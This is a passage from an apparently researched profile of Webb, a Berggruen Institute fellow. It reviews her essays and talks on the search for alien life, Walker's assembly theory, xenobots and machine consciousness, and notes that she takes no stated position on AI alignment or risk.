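The institute said that a fuller account was in development. An essay published on August 28 by Gardels (2026), *Subjective Perspective Makes Objective Reality 'Everywhere Whole'*, already sets out several of the participants' positions:

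- Seth holds that experience is a "controlled hallucination", the brain's best guess about the world, which signals from the senses keep tied to reality.
- Muhammad Faruque, who draws on Sufism and Islamic philosophy, argues that consciousness knows itself directly and must exist before it can know any object.
- Liu thinks that only the one who has an experience can judge whether it is real, so outside tests capture "only a shadow" of consciousness. He adds that building thinking machines may show whether a conscious being has to make up stories about itself.
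- Rovelli says that the mind is the behavior of the brain and that no metaphysical gap separates the soul from the body.

Gardels concludes that the knowing subject helps create reality from within, and compares Rovelli's view with that of the medieval mystic Meister Eckhart. The comparison obscures a disagreement between Rovelli, who explains the mind as part of nature, and Faruque, who treats consciousness as the basis of all other knowledge. Gardels does not report what Webb said in Venice, so none of these positions can be attributed to her.

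### Who has noticed?

Future Humans mostly produces events, websites, fiction and small publications, and there is little evidence of how many people they reach. Forbes covered Proxima Kósmos, and the anthology has a university press as its publisher, but the institute's descriptions of the websites and books include no visitor or sales figures. Many of the contributors are also program insiders. Liu, for example, helped run the writing workshop, wrote for Future Wunderkammer and went to Venice.

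Independent criticism of the program is also hard to find. The closest outside commentary is about speculative design, the practice of making objects for imagined futures, and is favorable. In *The Wunderkammer of the Future*, Tassinari (2018) uses the philosopher Walter Benjamin's ideas about history to interpret such work as a criticism of the belief that time moves in a straight line. Future Histories has much the same aim.

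A less friendly critic could say that detailed pictures of invented planets make guesses look like findings, and that no result could prove such work wrong. The makers can answer the first charge by pointing out that they label the relics as "not predictions" and attach commentaries to the invented histories. They would probably reply to the second that the work was never meant to predict anything. The institute's *Fiction and Futures* argues that storytelling lets people "try on our passions and fears of the future". The institute could test that claim about the work's effect on its audience by asking visitors what they think about life before and after they see the relics.

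## What has she said about life, mind and artificial intelligence?

Webb's writing for general readers starts with material from her dissertation and only gradually turns to machines. She wrote two essays for *Noema* as a fellow and published an interview there in 2025. She doesn't mention artificial intelligence in the first essay and mentions it once in the second. She has said more about it on stage and on the Berggruen Institute's podcast.

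### Earthly fears in outer space

In *Worlds Beyond Ours*, from February 2021, Webb argued that fear of disaster on Earth drives people to search beyond it for life and for places to live. She also thinks that seeing the Earth from space changes what people imagine for its future, and may lead them either to mend their ways or to dream of leaving.

Her first example is the Cold War. Two years after Lederberg and Haldane talked about a Soviet bomb on the Moon, a group that Lederberg chaired warned that radioactivity brought to another planet could harm any life there. Her second is the environmental movement, which adopted photographs of the whole Earth as its emblem. By 1979, scientists advising NASA were using the Earth as a model for spacecraft. They pictured a space station with linked compartments for plants, animals and people, each with its own light and temperature. They also noted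 that research on whether animals could complete a life cycle in space would matter for colonizing it.

Her third example is Elon Musk. Exobiologists had feared that bombs and microbes would destroy life on other planets. Musk wants to use both to make Mars habitable, which Webb calls an inversion of the old fears. He has said that thawing the planet's ice caps would take 10,000 nuclear bombs.

The inversion is less clear-cut than she suggests. Sagan's 1959 idea of seeding Venus, which she describes in her dissertation, shows that scientists already saw microbes as a tool when they began to worry about them as a threat. The pandemic is also a weak explanation for Musk's plans, since he was already tweeting about nuking Mars in 2019. The Cold War is her strongest example because the scientists recorded their fear of radioactivity in their reports.

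Webb objects to Musk on political grounds. She thinks private spaceflight offers adventure or rescue to a few rich people, who may take the Earth's troubles with them. She also thinks humans must learn to live more carefully with other species before they can live elsewhere. Supporters of a Mars colony would answer that a second home protects humanity from the disasters she lists. She treats that hope as a fantasy of escape and does not ask whether a colony would lower the risk.

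### Ladder, sphere and rhizome

A year later, in *The Ladder, The Sphere And The Rhizome*, Webb argued that how people divide the past into periods affects the future they try to build. She borrows the word "episteme" from the philosopher Michel Foucault, who used it for the unspoken rules that determine what can count as knowledge in a given era. Foucault held that a culture has only one episteme at a time, but Webb's can overlap and return, which makes them more like recurring pictures than eras.

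The ladder is the Great Chain of Being, which she had already used to sort astronomers' comparisons. She shows that thinkers used it for opposite purposes. Aristotle ranked women and slaves below free men, whereas John Locke and Immanuel Kant kept the ranking of species but argued for political equality among men. Kant also extended the ladder to other planets, placing nobler beings on Jupiter and Saturn and lesser ones on Venus and Mercury. The sphere covers ideas from Ptolemy's heavens to the view that the Earth's living things regulate the planet together.

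A rhizome is an underground stem that keeps growing after being cut in two. The French thinkers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari used it as an image for systems with no beginning or end. Webb's example of such a system is a huge fungus in Oregon that sends nutrients through long strands to its distant parts. She also points to the microbes in the human body, which affect health and make it harder to say where an individual ends.

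Webb suggests that the rhizome may suit the present best, and she clearly likes that it places humans among other species instead of above them. But she chose examples that fit. People who talk about "superhuman" AI still rank minds on a ladder, and she concedes that quantum physics and cosmology match none of her three images. The images help describe how people think, but they don't show that any one of them suits the present best.

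Webb says that when René Descartes wrote "I think, therefore I am" in 1637, he could not have predicted that "novel subjects like artificial intelligences" would challenge the idea of reason. She does not explain how, but she may mean that Descartes took thinking as proof of a thinker, while a program can produce reasoned text without anyone knowing whether it experiences anything. "Subjects" is a strong word, since philosophers usually keep it for beings with a point of view.

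### A different test for life

The third *Noema* piece, *A Roadmap To Alien Worlds* (April 2025), is credited to both Sara Walker and Webb, but it is an edited interview in which Webb asks Walker about Walker's own proposal. Walker is an astrobiologist who also worked on the institute's imaginary planets.

Many scientists define life as "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution", a definition from a NASA working group. In *Life doesn't have to be biological*, Walker rejects the idea that life must be a biological organism. She would rather explain life than define it, according to *Some Assembly Required* (2024), a review of her book in American Scientist. Her explanation uses assembly theory, which the chemist Lee Cronin first developed.

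The theory measures how much history an object needs. A chemist takes a molecule apart and counts the fewest joins that would rebuild it, reusing any piece already made. Walker compares this to rebuilding a smashed Lego castle. The same count works for words. Spelling BANANA one letter at a time takes five joins, but making NA, doubling it to NANA, making BA and joining BA to NANA takes only four.

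Chance can produce an object that takes a few joins to build. An object that takes very many is unlikely to form unless something keeps the intermediate pieces and builds on them, as evolution does. Walker hypothesizes that beyond some number of joins, only life can make such objects, and she says laboratory tests on molecules have supported this so far. She calls the history stored in a planet's objects its "acquired memory".

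Under this test, scientists would recognize alien life by what it makes, even if it did not share our biochemistry. Astronomers now look for particular gases in the atmospheres of distant planets. Walker wants them to ask instead how much history the whole atmosphere must have had.

She acknowledges the main difficulty, which is that atmospheric gases tend to be very simple molecules, even on Earth, and so need few joins. She suggests that the full mixture, and the way the gases interact, may reveal a longer history than any single gas. This is reasonable but incomplete, because sunlight and volcanoes also change an atmosphere over billions of years. She still needs a way to distinguish the effects of life from changes on a lifeless planet. She tells Webb that she is "just not sure" how much atmospheric data can reveal. In the meantime, she and Cronin are working toward a physical "planet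 simulator" in which they hope to start life from chemistry.

Walker likens the search for life to the search for gravitational waves, ripples in space and time that Einstein predicted in 1916 and physicists detected in 2015. Webb answers that the physicists had worked out the shape of the signal before they found it. SETI astronomers have no such description, and nobody can guarantee that humans would notice an alien message, let alone translate it. Walker agrees, and the same point counts against Walker's own search for now, because she cannot yet describe what a living atmosphere should look like in an astronomer's data.

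Webb also paraphrases Walker freely and sometimes inaccurately. She once sums up the theory as "when a system gains sufficient complexity, life can assemble itself", but Walker claims the reverse, that complex objects are evidence that life made them.

Walker then says that a planet with satellites and spacecraft is more "alive" than one with only plants and animals, because its objects took more history to make. Webb does not dispute this and observes that assembly theory could quantify it. The idea would appeal to her, since by then she had spent two years asking whether machines and living things belong in separate categories.

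### Embodied machines

At The World Around's 2023 summit, Webb asked, "How will future humans interact with artificial others?" The World Around reports that she called for a radical rethinking of consciousness, intelligence, agency and "liveliness". She grouped learning algorithms, brain-machine interfaces and xenobots together as "embodied machines".

Webb said that xenobots, tiny programmable organisms made of frog cells, raise "the possibility to really collaborate with machines to create new forms of life". The four inventors of xenobots designed them in computer simulations, then built them from living tissue. A xenobot could therefore be classed with frogs by its material or with robots by its origin. Webb also moderated the discussion at a public talk by the inventors, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Xenobots and Futures of Life*.

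Learning algorithms also blur the line between living things and machines, because they run on ordinary computers yet change their behavior in response to experience, as animals do. A brain-machine interface connects a person's nerve cells to a device so that the two carry out one task. In The World Around's summary, such interfaces "hint to a future of qualia exchange". Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.

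The xenobot is by far the strongest of these cases. An algorithm that learns shares one ability with animals, but that alone doesn't make it alive. Implants can already turn brain activity into words, but transferring one person's experience of red to another person's mind would be a different task, and it is unclear how anyone would check that it had worked.

The Berggruen Institute's *Embodiment*, an unsigned description of what seems to be the same project, predicts more boldly that such technologies, if fully developed, will "dismantle" the human as the main example of consciousness, intelligence and agency. Future Humans held meetings on the subject in Massachusetts and Los Angeles in 2023 and 2024. Participants toured the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, visited a perception laboratory at Caltech and took part in a "Transhumanist Cephalopod Evolution Workshop". Sam Kriegman, one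 of the xenobots' inventors, explained that simulation is appealing because a computer can run through billions of years of evolution and show how life might have turned out differently.

Josh Bongard, another of the inventors, thinks the blurring is old. He notes in Nautilus' *The Uncanny Valley of Xenobots* that the word "robot" comes from a play written more than a century ago, in which robots were made of biological muck. People only later began to picture robots as metal. This supports Webb's argument that the categories are unstable, but it makes the institute's talk of being "on the cusp of a radical redefinition" look overstated.

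### Conversations about other minds

Webb has also interviewed guests for *Futurology*, the Berggruen Institute's podcast, including the roboticist Vandi Verma, about artificial minds on Mars, and the artist Refik Anadol, about art made from "machine hallucinations". The institute's episode descriptions mostly summarize the guests' views, so they are better evidence of Webb's interests than of her beliefs.

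In November 2025 she spoke with the astrophysicist Adam Frank. He argues that searching for alien civilizations is also a way of seeing our own species differently, according to the Berggruen Institute's *How to Spot an Alien Civilization* (2025). His argument is close to Webb's reflexive alienation.

*Futurology*, an automated digest from the podcast directory Rephonic, records a question to Frank about the noosphere, the Soviet scientist Vladimir Vernadsky's name for human culture as a force acting on the planet. Webb had raised the idea with Walker that spring, saying that Vernadsky had only glimpsed how much humans were changing the Earth and that computers, satellites and climate models later made it plain.

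An episode with David Gruber followed two weeks after the Frank episode. Gruber founded a project that uses AI to study sperm whale clicks. According to the Berggruen Institute's *Futurology* notes, translators cannot safely assume that whales want to talk to us. Gruber cares less about fluency than about approaching whales with humility. AI has a different role in this conversation, as a tool for understanding another mind.

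The March 2026 episode with Christof Koch dealt directly with machine consciousness. In its description, the Berggruen Institute says the newest AI models can convince users that they are "very much alive inside" and asks whether a test could check whether this is true.

Koch's consciousness meter already has a medical use. It is meant to show whether coma patients are truly in a vegetative state, according to the Allen Institute's *Building a consciousness meter with Christof Koch*. The British magazine The Psychologist describes the method, known as "zap and zip". Doctors stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse, record the response through electrodes on the scalp, and measure how far a computer can compress the recording. A conscious brain gives a more complex response, which compresses less.

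Koch bases his view of machines on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's physical structure, not its behavior. It follows, according to the abstract of his talk in CBMM's *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test for consciousness?*, that conventional computers could simulate human behavior and still experience nothing. Building a conscious machine would take hardware modeled on the brain. In the Templeton Foundation's *Consciousness at the Core of the Cosmos*, he calls the friendship and romance that people find with chatbots "deep fake".

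Someone who doubts the theory therefore has no meter reading to rely on. Even in hospitals, researchers can calibrate the device only on humans, who can say afterward whether they were aware. The astronomers Webb studied have the same difficulty because they have only one inhabited planet to learn from.

### AI safety and "artificial others"

Webb's public work on AI concerns how people perceive and classify other minds. She takes no position on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), catastrophic risk from AI, regulation or the moral status of AI systems in her essays, her profile or the published accounts of her talks and interviews. She may have touched on these subjects in the podcast, where her conversations with Frank, Gruber and Koch each last more than an hour.

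In her 2021 essay, she names nuclear war, carbon emissions and a deadly virus as ways humanity might destroy itself, but not AI. She came closest to discussing alignment in her fellowship proposal, where she asked how computation could give a machine ethical parameters. She does not return to that question in any of the *Noema* pieces.

Her profile at the Berggruen Institute includes the question of how humans will relate to microbes, rhizomes, sperm whales, AIs and possible aliens. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier would object to including AIs. On an episode of *Futurology* with a different interviewer, he argued that treating AI as a creature instead of a tool lets corporations own the work of millions and hides the people behind the code. Webb could answer that many users already treat chatbots as companions, so it is worth asking how people and chatbots will get along, whether or not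 the chatbots are conscious. That answer would justify the question she asked in 2023, but not her description of AIs as "subjects" in 2022.
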